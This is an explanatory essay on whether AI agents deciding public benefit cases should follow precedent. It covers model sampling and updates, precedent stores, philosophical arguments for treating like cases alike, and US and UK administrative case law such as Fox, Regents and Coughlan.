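# Should AI agents in public administration be bound by their own past decisions?

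## What would it mean to bind an AI agent to its past decisions?

Public bodies decide large numbers of similar cases, such as who receives a benefit, who owes tax and who gets a permit. Some have begun to give part of this work to AI agents, which Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, define as systems that are built on large language models and that have some autonomy and access to tools. Officials and courts have long treated past decisions as precedents, meaning reasons to decide later, similar cases the same way. Whether AI agents should follow precedents, and how strictly, is a question of fairness between claimants and also of engineering, because a language model by itself keeps no record of its past decisions.

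A hypothetical agency sometimes pays people more benefit than the law allows. It normally recovers the money, but it may waive recovery where repayment would cause hardship. The law sets no threshold for hardship, so the agency has discretion, meaning it can choose between several lawful outcomes. In March, its AI agent waives Ms A's debt of 1,200 euros. In June, after a model update, the agent refuses a waiver to Mr B, who owes the same amount and whose file matches hers in every respect relevant to hardship. Nobody at the agency has changed the policy in between. Mr B learns of Ms A's case and complains.

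His complaint is easy to confuse with two others. One is the complaint Ms A would have if the agency ran her file again in June and the new model's output was a refusal. Her waiver would be protected by finality, the rule that a decision already given to a person stands unless the law allows the agency to reopen it. US veterans' law has a strong version of this rule. When the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) finds a fact in a claimant's favour, the finding binds later decision-makers on that claim unless it contains a clear and unmistakable error, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). Finality would not help Mr B, because he has never had a decision in his favour.

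The other complaint would rest on published policy. If the agency's manual promised a waiver to anyone below a certain income, Mr B could cite the manual, and his argument wouldn't depend on Ms A's case. Policy and past decisions usually support the same outcome, but not always. A manual may allow either outcome, as it does here. Or Ms A's waiver may have breached the manual, in which case Mr B is asking the agency to repeat a mistake.

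Mr B wants consistency between different people, which is the subject from here on. This kind of consistency has the least written support, since he has no letter addressed to him or paragraph of a manual to rely on, only a decision about somebody else.

### How tightly a precedent could bind

At one extreme, the agent is not bound at all. It decides each file afresh, and if the refusal is lawful on its own, Ms A's case is irrelevant. A language model works this way by default.

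A mild form of binding is a duty to notice and explain. The agency may refuse Mr B, but it has to acknowledge that it decided Ms A's case the other way and give good reasons for the change, which makes the refusal a reasoned departure. For example, it might say that many people who received waivers in March could have paid in instalments. Mr B may still lose, but he has a reason he can contest. "The new model weighed the file differently" would not satisfy the duty, because it explains what caused the change without justifying it.

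Under a presumption, Ms A's outcome is the starting point, and Mr B gets his waiver unless there are strong reasons to refuse it. A change in the law or a plain error in the March decision would probably be a strong enough reason. The point about instalments might well not be, because it is a second opinion on a question where the March view was also lawful.

Strict binding removes even that possibility, so Ms A's case settles Mr B's. The agency could avoid this only by distinguishing the cases, which means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs from it in a relevant way. Distinguishing is available at every strength of binding, but the example stipulates that these two cases have no relevant differences. The agency must therefore keep granting the waiver in cases like these, even if the March waiver was a mistake.

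Even the mild duty to explain has a technical requirement, since a person or a program must be able to find Ms A's case in June.

### How a language model turns a case file into a decision

Older benefits software follows rules that programmers wrote by hand. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these systems from general-purpose models, which developers train on broad tasks such as predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers usually build agentic systems by giving such a model tools and letting it work in repeated steps.

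In the waiver case, the agent first combines the agency's instructions, the debt notice, bank statements and Ms A's letter into one long text. The model uses that text to compute a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text contains a verdict, such as "waive", after some pages of reasoning, and ordinary software copies the verdict into the case record.

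Sampling means picking the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens those probabilities. If s(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose, to simplify, that everything in Ms A's file comes down to one choice between two tokens, and that at temperature 1 "waive" has a probability of 60 per cent and "refuse" 40. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 69 to 31; at temperature 2 it is about 55 to 45. As the temperature approaches zero, "waive" wins every time. At temperature 1, a hundred people with exactly her file would receive about sixty waivers and forty refusals. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term outcome consistency for whether an agent consistently succeeds or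 fails on repeated attempts at the same task, and warns that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust. A temperature of zero removes most of this variation, though in practice not all of it.

A version update replaces one fixed release of the model with another. The internal numbers that produce the scores change, so the same file gets different scores. If the June version gives "waive" 45 per cent, then at temperature 1 the number of waivers among those hundred people falls from about sixty to about forty-five. Near temperature zero, all hundred go from waiver to refusal on the day of the update. A low temperature therefore makes each version more consistent but makes the change between versions more abrupt for borderline files. The agency may have little say over when that change happens because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, outside companies often design and train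 general-purpose models, beyond the full control of the organisations that deploy them.

Deciding Ms A's case does not itself alter the model. Her case can affect the decision in June only if someone arranges for it to be included in the model's input along with Mr B's file. Retrieval does this by searching a collection for relevant documents and adding them to the input. The collection could be the agency's manual or a precedent store, which is a searchable record of past cases and their outcomes. Agent memory works similarly, except that the agent writes the notes itself and loads them again in later sessions. Notes stored outside the model remain after the model is updated, but the new version may produce a different result from the same notes. In both cases the past decision is only more input text, and neither method guarantees that the output will follow it.

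The duty to explain is also difficult to fulfil because, as Rystrøm and colleagues caution, a model's written explanation does not necessarily reflect the basis of its decision. An agent could write a fluent paragraph distinguishing Mr B's case from Ms A's whether or not anything in it led to the refusal.

### Whose decisions are the agent's "own"?

Mr B's claim depends heavily on whose past decisions count.

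If the unit is one model version, he has no claim, because the June version has never processed Ms A's file. Each new version would start with an empty record, so an agency could clear away awkward precedents by installing an update. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that a VA official told Congress the department updates its claims-processing tool about every six to eight weeks. If precedents lapsed with each update of a tool like that, they would last two months at most.

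The unit could instead be the deployed system, meaning the model together with its instructions, search tools and memory, and it would remain the same unit when the agency updates it. Ms A's waiver would then count as one of the system's own past decisions, but a waiver that a human caseworker granted on the same facts in February would not, nor would one from a different system in another regional office.

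If the unit is the agency, all of these decisions count. This gives Mr B the most decisions to rely on, but the agency's record may also include refusals on the same facts, which the agency can cite against him.

An AI agent's "own" past decisions seem best understood as the agency's. Mr B owes his money to the agency, the refusal letter comes from the agency, and administrative law places its duties on the agency. Which software ran in which month is an internal matter. Agencies often replace a model because it decided badly, and it would be perverse to bind the new version to the old one's errors. That is a serious argument for the narrower readings, but the agency can instead give those errors as its reason for departing from Ms A's case, and Mr B can dispute that reason. Nobody has to pretend that someone else made the March decision. Strict binding doesn't allow such a reason, so the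 more strictly an agency has to follow precedent, the more tempting it becomes to define "own" narrowly.

### What agencies were using in 2025 and 2026

The US government's public inventory of its AI uses grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) linked the entries across three annual releases and found that entries often named who could review or correct an output but rarely explained how officials weighed that output against other evidence. It can therefore be hard to tell from the inventory how far software merely assists a decision.

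In one VA programme, software does make decisions, but it can only grant claims and passes the rest to staff. Since 2020 VA has been automating claims from the survivors of veterans who died of service-connected conditions. The system extracts data from death certificates and application forms and applies predefined rules. If the rules are met, it can grant the benefit and issue the letter with no human involved. The software is hand-coded, with no language model making the choice, and it shows that consistency alone has little value, because a defect in a fixed rule recurs in every case where the rule applies. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that the system granted about 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024. The available evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect. At least 7,000 of the notices omitted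 the findings in the claimant's favour. That omission matters for precedent as well as for finality, because a later decision-maker cannot tell which cases resemble a decision that does not state its facts.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses software to help employees decide disability claims. One tool, Automated Decision Support, collects service dates, locations and other evidence and shows an employee which requirements the veteran has met. A VA official told Congress that it "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", Government Executive reported, and U.S. Medicine quoted another official as saying that a trained employee decides every disability claim. But VA employees described an automated claims tool whose mistakes can delay or deny benefits, according to Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*. *VA Disability Benefits*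 (Thomas, 2026), testimony from the chief scientist of Congress's audit office, noted that VA also expects generative AI to be capable of "preliminary adjudication" of claims.

In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR in six states. It covers prior authorisation, the approval that a provider must seek before giving certain treatments. Companies under contract use AI to evaluate the requests. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refusal, so the AI's formal role in refusals is to assist. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, doubts that this safeguard is enough, because AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. EFF also reported that the companies can earn up to 20 per cent of the savings associated with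 the care they deny. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) says that the released records show delays, denials of care and reports of patient harm. WISeR also raises the question of whose past decisions should bind a system. If each company's system were bound only by its own, two patients with the same condition and the same insurer could get opposite results, and neither could cite the other's case.

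The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, is piloting something closer to an agent in the sense used here. Its machine-learning models already flag suspicious tax returns. The new tool would do the clerical work that follows, organising the correspondence, summarising the taxpayer's reply, and "build[ing] a case" for an employee to decide, according to an IRS official in FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026). The official gave no date for deployment. The employee's decision would still depend on what the file contains, as Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) argues. In its hypothetical, a taxpayer encloses a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer, and the summary reads "address documents provided". If two taxpayers sent the same papers but got different summaries, a consistent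 employee could treat them differently without knowing it. Binding such an agent to its past decisions would therefore have to cover its summaries as well as the final decision.

Estonia's Bürokratt is even further from making decisions. It began as a hand-coded chatbot that answered citizens' questions. Rystrøm and colleagues describe an upgrade in which a language model will query the state's databases to answer more complex questions. Inconsistent answers could mislead people, but they would not determine what anyone is entitled to.

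None of the American programmes officially lets software refuse a person without human involvement, so Mr B's automated refusal goes further than they do. Growing caseloads may push agencies to automate refusals too. Cases rose by 55 per cent in 2025 at some German social courts, which largely blame AI-generated claims, Schmitz and colleagues report. For now, a system like VA's for survivors can only grant claims. If only its own decisions counted as precedents, every precedent would favour paying, and refusals by human staff on comparable facts would be left out.

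## Why should public bodies decide like cases alike?

Mr B's complaint assumes that a decision about Ms A is a reason to decide his case the same way. People rarely accept such a reason outside institutions. A company that orders stationery from one supplier in January may go elsewhere in June, and the first supplier has no grounds to complain. This example is from *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the legal philosopher Grant Lamond's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Individuals use their past decisions as a shortcut to the right answer, and reconsider when they have doubts. Courts and agencies often follow a past decision whether or not they still believe it was right.

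Precedent is hard to justify because it matters when the current decider disagrees with the earlier decision. If the agency still agreed in June with the March waiver, it would grant Mr B one on the merits, and Ms A's case would make no difference. Schauer (2007), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, uses this point to distinguish precedent from ordinary argument by analogy. Precedent also has obvious drawbacks. Waldron (2012), in *Stare Decisis and the Rule of Law*, points out that a litigant may lose a case that an unconstrained court would have decided better, and that lawyers and judges put immense effort into finding old cases and arguing about what they mean. (Stare decisis, Latin for standing by things decided, is the lawyers' name for the doctrine.) Jurists have offered about a dozen justifications, which Waldron calls a "haphazard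 variety". Five could plausibly apply to an agency that grants waivers.

### The arguments for following precedent

Mr B would probably appeal to equal treatment. A public body acts unfairly if it treats two people differently when there is no relevant difference between them, and there is none between him and Ms A. Finality prevents the agency from taking back her waiver, so it can treat them equally only by granting him one too.

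Predictability is another reason to follow precedent. In the simplest version of the argument, past decisions create expectations, people suffer when an agency disappoints those expectations, and the agency should therefore decide as it did before. Lamond finds this circular because only legitimate expectations count, and a past decision creates a legitimate expectation only if the agency already follows its past decisions or has some independent reason to.

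A better version begins with the fact that officials make mistakes and disagree, so outsiders cannot predict a decision just by working out the right answer. Decisions are easier to predict if officials follow earlier ones, which helps people plan, so an agency has some reason to follow even mistaken decisions. A debt adviser who had seen thirty waivers like Ms A's could tell Mr B whether to apply for one or start arranging instalments, even though he did not run up his debt in reliance on her waiver. Lamond would weigh this benefit against the harm that a bad decision does, so the argument supports a presumption in favour of following past decisions more easily than a strict duty to follow them.

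One argument for deciding like cases alike is that it restrains arbitrary power, which concerns officials more than claimants. Officials should use public power under general norms, not according to their own preferences. A decision about one person meets that standard only if it rests on a norm that would apply to anyone in the same position. If the next official ignores the norm, the first decision did not rest on a general norm after all. Later officials should therefore apply the norm unless they have good reason to replace it.

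Waldron builds the case for precedent in layers, starting with the first decision, before any precedent exists. The first judge has to work out what existing law implies for the case and base the decision on a general norm. Later judges must not undercut that norm and should not overturn it lightly. Waldron takes this focus on the first decision from Schauer's 1987 essay *Precedent*, which observed that today "is also tomorrow's yesterday". An official who expects a decision to govern later cases has a reason to take more care over it.

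An agency can decide like cases alike without stating a precise rule in every decision. In *Setting precedents without making norms?*, Stevens (2020) agrees that judges owe reasons in each case but argues that they may sometimes better help general norms develop by leaving the exact wording open. In Ms A's case, the agency might record that rent took most of her income without fixing a percentage for everyone else.

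A more modest reason to decide like cases alike is to save effort. Deciding a case well takes time, and an earlier official has already spent that time on the same question. The later official should therefore reuse the answer and spend the time on other waiting cases.

A final reason is respect for earlier judgment. If the earlier official was as capable as the present one and saw equivalent evidence, the present official's disagreement is only weak evidence that the earlier decision was wrong. This argument works well when a lower court follows a higher one with more expertise. *Precedent and Fairness* (Perry, 2023) explains that it works less well when an institution follows itself, because a court is usually no better or worse at law in one year than it is four years later. Respect for earlier judgment therefore gives an agency reason to trust its March view as much as its June view,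 but not more.

### The case against equality

Peters (1996), in *Foolish Consistency*, accepts that precedent can be worth following for its consequences, such as letting people plan. He argues against the belief that consistency between decisions has value in itself, and in particular that equality requires it.

Following the legal scholar Peter Westen, Peters argues that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is a tautology. Two people are "like" when they share the features that determine how an official should treat them. The maxim therefore means only that people who should be treated the same should be treated the same, and an official who already knows the right treatment learns nothing from it.

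Peters illustrates this with two candidates who get the same failing score in a bar exam. The authorities admit one to legal practice because of a clerical error and correctly refuse the other. The maxim does not help the refused candidate, because both should have been refused. To claim admission, the refused candidate needs a stronger principle, under which the first admission is itself a reason for the second, regardless of how it came about.

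Peters thinks that this stronger principle defeats itself. Admitting the second candidate would make that candidate equal to the first but unequal to everyone whose exam the authorities had marked correctly. The principle also carries earlier mistakes into later cases. Suppose a judge lets a bad claim proceed because he finds the plaintiff attractive. If a second judge follows that ruling, the next plaintiff's success depends partly on a stranger's looks and on which of the two reached the courthouse first.

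Many people would still feel that something is wrong when the second plaintiff loses. Peters can explain this feeling without appealing to equality. Two different outcomes on the same facts show that at least one decision was unjust, and they may also damage confidence in the courts.

The objection is strongest when the first mistake was a refusal. Suppose that in February the agent had refused a waiver to a Ms C because it misread her debts as savings. Refusing the next person with the same finances would not help Ms C and would wrong somebody else. Perry gives the more extreme example that executing one innocent defendant is no reason, not even a weak one, to execute another.

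One possible principle is that an agency should repeat its mistakes when they favour people and correct them when they don't. Perry rejects this principle as a basis for precedent in courts, because a generous result for one party to a lawsuit is usually harsh for the other. That objection has less force against Mr B, who has no private opponent. But his waiver would still cost public money, and Lamond would describe Ms A's mistaken waiver as undeserved good fortune that gives no one else a claim. Courts also commonly refuse to let people claim equality in illegality.

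Schauer came to share some of this scepticism about the maxim, though not about precedent. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, he argues that the maxim is a poor foundation for precedent because a court rarely faces a question identical to one it has decided before. He finds better foundations in stability, predictability and constraint on deciders. His point about rarity seems weaker for a benefits agency. A supreme court hears unusual disputes, but an agency may receive hundreds of overpayment files that differ only in names and dates.

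### When the law allows more than one answer

The argument that equality is redundant works only if one of the two decisions is wrong. Peters says that the two plaintiffs cannot both have received justice, because the same criteria apply to both. In the waiver case, neither decision has to be wrong, because the agency had discretion to grant Ms A's waiver and would have discretion to refuse Mr B's. An instruction to decide each case correctly therefore allows both decisions.

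Equality matters when other reasons do not settle how a case should be decided. In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Marmor (2004) says the interesting cases are those that reasons do not fully determine, since otherwise the reasons alone would justify deciding both cases the same way. Lamond agrees, and gives the example of someone who innocently buys stolen goods. Some legal systems let the buyer keep them, while others return them to the original owner. Both people are blameless, and arguably neither has the better claim. A legal system can reasonably choose either rule, but once it has chosen, a later buyer can object if a court applies the other rule to that buyer alone.

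In such cases most of Peters's objections no longer apply. Granting Mr B a waiver would not repeat an injustice or set him apart from people whom the agency had treated correctly. His objection about chance still applies, because if the agent had happened to refuse the first applicant in March, following precedent would mean refusing everyone like her. The reply is that something arbitrary has to settle an open question, and precedent means that chance settles it once for everyone afterwards, rather than possibly again for each person.

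Mr B would seem to have a complaint if an agency that exercises public power decided Ms A's case with care and then tossed a coin over his. A critic who says he has lost nothing he was entitled to, because entitlements depend only on his own circumstances, would have to deny this.

Perry extends the argument to cases in which there may be only one right answer but nobody knows for certain which it is. His principle is weaker than the one Peters attacks. If the agency treated the first person correctly, fairness favours treating the next person the same way; if it treated the first person incorrectly, fairness is silent. Let p(old) be the probability that the earlier decision was correct and p(new) the probability that the decider's present view is correct. C is the value of a correct decision and F is the extra value of a fair one. If nothing else is at stake, the decider should follow precedent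 when

p(old) × (C + F) > p(new) × C.

If the two deciders are equally reliable, the probabilities cancel and the condition becomes F > 0, so fairness breaks the tie. Perry compares the choice to picking one of two closed boxes. One of them contains $100, and the right-hand box pays a $50 bonus if the money is inside it. The right-hand box is worth $75 on average and the other $50, so the bonus makes the right-hand box the better choice, even though it is still worth nothing if it turns out to be empty.

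In 2020, the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana abortion law because it had struck down a nearly identical Texas law four years earlier, even though most of the justices thought the earlier ruling was wrong. Seven of the eight justices from the first case also heard the second, and the court deliberated for seventeen weeks each time. Perry infers that neither court was more likely to be correct, so the later one was right to follow the earlier one.

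Following precedent can be the better choice even when the new decider is somewhat better than the old one. If p(new) is 0.6 and p(old) is 0.4, the condition holds as long as fairness is worth more than half as much as correctness. Perry admits to having no proper argument about how much fairness is worth. But when both answers are lawful, the two probabilities are 1, and giving fairness any weight favours Mr B.

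### What changes when the decider is software

Saving effort gives AI agents little reason to follow precedent. A language model can read Mr B's file and reach a fresh decision at very little cost, while searching a precedent store for Ms A's case and comparing the two files adds work. Precedent could still save time for the staff who review the agent's decisions and for claimants deciding whether to appeal.

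Respect for earlier judgment also becomes less reliable. Perry's tie depends on courts changing slowly, but a model update can change an agent's abilities overnight. Suppose the March version is right about a type of question half the time and the June version 90 per cent of the time. When the two disagree, following the March decision would make sense only if fairness were worth more than 0.8 times as much as correctness. A large number of precedents is also weaker evidence when they all come from one model version, because thirty waivers it granted on similar facts are closer to one opinion than to the thirty that separate caseworkers would have given.

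A more accurate model is a good reason to depart from old findings on questions with a right answer, such as whether a bank statement shows savings or a loan. But greater accuracy doesn't justify moving the threshold for hardship, where the old and new answers were both lawful. An agency that wants a stricter threshold has to defend it as a policy choice.

Restraint on power probably becomes more important when AI agents make the decisions. In an office of fifty caseworkers, one who is unusually harsh affects only the people whose cases they handle. In *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, Bell (2021) describes the variation among such front-line officials as a central problem of bureaucracy and expects algorithms to reduce it. But Bell also warns that the data specialists who choose the training data and adjust the algorithm take over much of the officials' influence, and that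 agency leaders without technical knowledge may find these specialists harder to supervise than the officials.

An edit to one instruction can then change the outcome for every claimant. Decisions made after the edit may all be consistent with each other, so detecting the change would require comparing Mr B's case with an earlier one, such as Ms A's. If the agency must follow her case or give good reasons for departing from it, the people who control the system cannot quietly change what counts as hardship.

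The agency could instead restrain them by publishing a precise rule, which would make decisions easier to predict. But precise rules fit individuals badly. Bell gives the example of a 1960 US regulation that barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60 because the risk of a heart attack rises with age, although many older pilots were at lower risk than younger colleagues. Precedents can account for more of a person's circumstances, which is presumably why a legislature would leave hardship undefined.

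### Arbitrariness at scale and the case for lotteries

Uniform decisions can also do harm that varied ones would not. Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that it is wrong to exclude someone systematically for an arbitrary reason, although an arbitrary decision is not, in general, a special moral wrong. If one employer rejects an applicant for an arbitrary reason, the applicant can try another. If many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, that reason can shut the applicant out of a broad range of jobs.

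A benefits agency reaches that scale with a single system, because nobody else can waive Mr B's debt. Suppose the agent tends to refuse people whose letters are short. Someone who writes short letters would sometimes get a sympathetic human caseworker, but may be refused every time by a single model. If the agent treated those refusals as precedents, the pattern would be harder to break. So the argument counts against following any past decision whose basis nobody can defend, and in favour of recording the basis for each decision. It doesn't show that the agency should vary its decisions on purpose, since the agency could stop penalising short letters instead.

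Jain, Creel and Wilson defend deliberate variation in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024). They argue that when a good cannot go to everyone with a claim to it, fair allocation often requires randomness. A system that always picks the highest scores gives nothing to people just below the cut-off, however small or uncertain the difference. A lottery can respect their claims too, by giving each person a chance that reflects the strength of their claim.

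A fair lottery conflicts with precedent, because one person's win gives the next person no right to win. If an agency had money for 100 waivers and 160 equally deserving applicants, a lottery would give each applicant a 62.5 per cent chance. If the agency instead treated the first waiver as a precedent, the first 100 people to apply would get all the money, and their place in the queue may have nothing to do with need. Peters objects to letting chance determine how courts treat people but makes an exception for lotteries over scarce resources.

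The case for a lottery depends on scarcity, though. If the agency has enough waivers for everyone in Mr B's position, drawing lots would refuse some of them for no purpose. The argument also does not excuse nondeterminism, which means that a system can give different outputs for an identical input. A model that grants a waiver in 60 per cent of identical cases at temperature 1 gives those people equal odds, but the odds come from the model's token probabilities. Nobody at the agency chose them as a fair share, and they may change at the next update. In a proper lottery, the agency would set the odds openly and give the same odds to people with equal claims, so a duty to treat like cases alike would still apply to the odds.

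### Do language models already follow precedent?

An agency might hope that a language model will follow precedent without being designed to, because it extends patterns from the past. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026), an essay written in 2024 and posted in May 2026, argues that a judge finds patterns in earlier cases and extends them to a new dispute, much as a model finds statistical patterns in its training data and extends them to a new prompt, such as completing "Once upon a" with "time". In Caputo's comparison, training data corresponds to precedent, and the model's output is a kind of holding, which is what a court decides.

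When several rulings fit the earlier cases equally well, a judge chooses among them by considering justice or policy. A similar choice arises among a model's plausible outputs, and Caputo gives the role of those further considerations to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to follow human values. One alignment method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, uses written principles, while another uses example cases. Legal theorists have argued for a century about how principles and cases should interact, so the suggestion that AI developers could learn from them is reasonable.

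The analogy between training data and precedent does not extend to authority, which matters for whether a model is bound by past decisions. Lamond distinguishes decisions that are good evidence of what the law requires from precedents in the common-law sense, which partly make the law what it is. One such precedent can settle a case, whereas one document in a training set has almost no effect, and a thousand web pages of bad advice about overpayments could easily outweigh Ms A's waiver. On Schauer's account, a judge follows precedent by reaching a result that the judge would otherwise reject. That disagreement has no clear counterpart in a model, because a model that produces "waive" because its training made that word likely has not set aside a contrary view out of respect for an earlier case.

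Training the model further on the agency's own decisions would narrow the gap, because the patterns would at least come from the right institution. But it would blend thousands of decisions, including ones the agency regrets, into a general tendency. If the agency concluded that Ms A's waiver was a mistake, it could remove her case from a precedent store, just as a court can overrule one precedent and leave the rest in place. Removing her case's influence from a trained model would be much harder.

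## How far does administrative law bind public bodies to their past decisions?

If an agency has granted Ms A a waiver, most courts would treat it as relevant to Mr B's case but not decisive. In most legal systems a public body may change its mind, but it has to do so openly and for a reason. A legislature that gives an agency discretion usually expects it to learn and to respond to new circumstances, so judges are reluctant to hold it to its first decision. But they also distrust officials who cannot explain why they treated two people differently.

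Legal systems differ on what triggers the duty to be consistent, which may be a promise, a published policy, a settled practice or a single earlier decision. Remedies also differ. Many courts only order the agency to decide again, and it may then refuse again with better reasons. A German court can sometimes order the agency to grant the benefit. Judges developed nearly all of these doctrines for human officials, and some legislatures have since added rules for automated decisions.

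### The American test for a change of position

Federal courts in the United States set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", a standard that Congress laid down in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An unexplained reversal can fail this standard even if the agency could lawfully have taken the new position from the start. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court restated its test for such reversals:

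1. The court checks whether the agency departed from an existing policy. If it did not, the test ends there.
2. If it did, the agency must have shown that it knew it was changing position.
3. The agency must have given good reasons for the new policy.
4. The agency must have considered serious reliance, which means that people had arranged their affairs around the old policy.
5. If the agency fails, the court normally sends the matter back for a new decision. An error that made no difference may not require this, but the justices left the limits of that exception open.

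The U.S. Supreme Court (2009) set a low standard for good reasons in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, a dispute about swearing on television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long tolerated a single expletive if the speaker did not mean it literally. It ended that tolerance in 2004 and later found two awards shows on the Fox network indecent. An appeals court wanted the FCC to show that the new rule served the statute at least as well as the old one. The Supreme Court disagreed and ruled for the FCC, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not distinguish between an agency's first decision and a later one that revises it. The new policy has to be lawful, and the agency has to have good reasons for it and believe it is better. Deliberately changing the policy is enough to show that belief.

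The FCC easily met the court's test. It had openly rejected its staff's earlier rulings, and it argued that an expletive offends because of its literal meaning, so distinguishing literal from non-literal uses made little sense. But the court's reasoning depends on someone having chosen the change. If a model update makes an AI agent refuse waivers it used to grant, and nobody at the agency notices, the refusals are not evidence that the agency prefers to refuse them.

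Under *Fox*, an agency that changes a policy sometimes has to explain more than it would for a brand-new one, for example when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the old ones or when people have relied heavily on the old policy. *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016) involved such reliance. Since 1978 the Department of Labor had taken the view that car dealers did not owe overtime pay to service advisers, the employees who sell repairs and maintenance. In 2011 it issued a rule saying that dealers did owe it. The department said little more than that it had considered the public's comments and that its reading of the statute was reasonable. Dealers had negotiated pay around the old position for decades and could face substantial liability under the new one. The Supreme Court held that a rule with so little explanation could not carry the force of law.

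An agency must also defend a decision on the grounds it gave when it took it. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that let some 700,000 people who had come to the country as children work and protected them from deportation. Nobody disputed that the department could end the programme, but in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) the Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary. The department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while withdrawing the other benefits, and it had not assessed how far people had come to rely on the programme. Nine months after the decision, a new secretary offered further reasons, which the court refused to consider because the department had not given them at the time. Under the same rule, a benefits agency could not refuse Mr B in June and then work out in court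 how his case differed from Ms A's.

All of this depends on the claimant showing that a policy changed, and the e-cigarette companies in *Wages* mostly could not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to authorise about 1.2 million products in its first wave of decisions. Two makers of flavoured liquids complained that the FDA's guidance had led them to expect a more lenient standard. For example, the FDA had never explicitly said that they must compare fruit and dessert flavours with tobacco flavours. The court held that this requirement followed predictably from guidance that had stressed comparisons between products and the appeal of sweet flavours to the young. The FDA's statements about scientific evidence were too vague to amount to a commitment.

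This part of the test is awkward because an agency that says little in advance has little to explain later. It is also hard to challenge an agency's account of how it reached a decision. An internal FDA memorandum had described the absence of certain long-term or randomised studies as a "fatal flaw". The FDA said it had not used the memorandum in deciding the applications, and the court accepted this because the companies had not made a strong showing of bad faith.

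The companies did better on the issue of their marketing plans, which the FDA had called "critical" and then declined to read, to save time. The FDA no longer disputed that this was an error but argued that it was harmless, because the agency had read materially indistinguishable plans from other companies and refused those applications too. The Supreme Court left that argument for the appeals court to decide.

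### Decisions that an agency designates as precedents

A claimant can more easily identify an agency's position if the agency has said which of its decisions count as precedent. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, commissioned a report on this practice in 2022. Its researchers examined nearly twenty systems in which agencies hear appeals against their own decisions. According to Walker, Wasserman and Wiener's *Precedent in Agency Adjudication*, they found that some agencies treat every appellate decision as precedent, others select a few, and many have given the question little thought.

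The Social Security Administration and the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which both handle large numbers of benefit claims, treat none of their decisions as precedents and rely instead on detailed regulations and guidance. The board issued nearly 100,000 decisions in one year, about twice as many as all the federal courts of appeals combined.

*Adoption of Recommendations* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 2023) defines a precedential decision as one whose holding the agency's adjudicators must follow unless they can distinguish the facts or until the agency overrules it. It does not tell agencies to adopt such a system, but suggests that they consider whether their decisions are written in a useful form, whether they mostly turn on the facts of one case, and whether there are too many for adjudicators to find the relevant ones. Ms A's waiver would be a poor candidate for precedent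 on all three counts. It is also a front-line decision, and even the officials who hold hearings rarely issue precedents.

Finding the relevant decisions looks like a less serious problem now that software can search a large archive. The other two objections remain. Later officials may learn little from a waiver that depended on one woman's rent and income, however easily they find it.

The recommendation advises agencies that select precedents to favour decisions that answer a new question, clear up confusion or reconcile conflicting results. If caseworkers had disagreed for months about whether a high rent amounts to hardship, an appeal decision that settled the point would be a good candidate. Lower-level officials, including the one handling Mr B's file, would then have to follow it. The head of the agency would be much less strictly bound, because the agency could still overrule the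 decision, though under the recommendation it should do so expressly and explain why.

The Administrative Conference also advises agencies to let people cite decisions that are not precedents, so Mr B could at least point to Ms A's case. The agency has less freedom to cite old cases against him. The Freedom of Information Act generally bars a federal agency from using a decision as precedent against a private party unless it has indexed the decision and posted it online, so unpublished refusals would not help the agency much.

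### Promises and published policies in the United Kingdom

British courts give the strongest protection to people to whom a public body has made a promise. Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, moved out of a hospital in 1993 after her health authority assured her and a few other patients that the new facility would be their home for as long as they chose. Five years later the authority decided to close it. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that the promise had created a legitimate expectation, meaning one that the law protects, and that breaking it would be an abuse of power.

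The judges in *Coughlan* examined the decision unusually closely. In many cases an authority only has to take its earlier policy into account, or consult people before changing it. In this case the court itself weighed the unfairness to Miss Coughlan against the public interest, and found no interest strong enough to outweigh it. The judges expected such cases to involve one person or a small group, and a promise resembling a contract. Mr B received no promise, so he would need a different argument.

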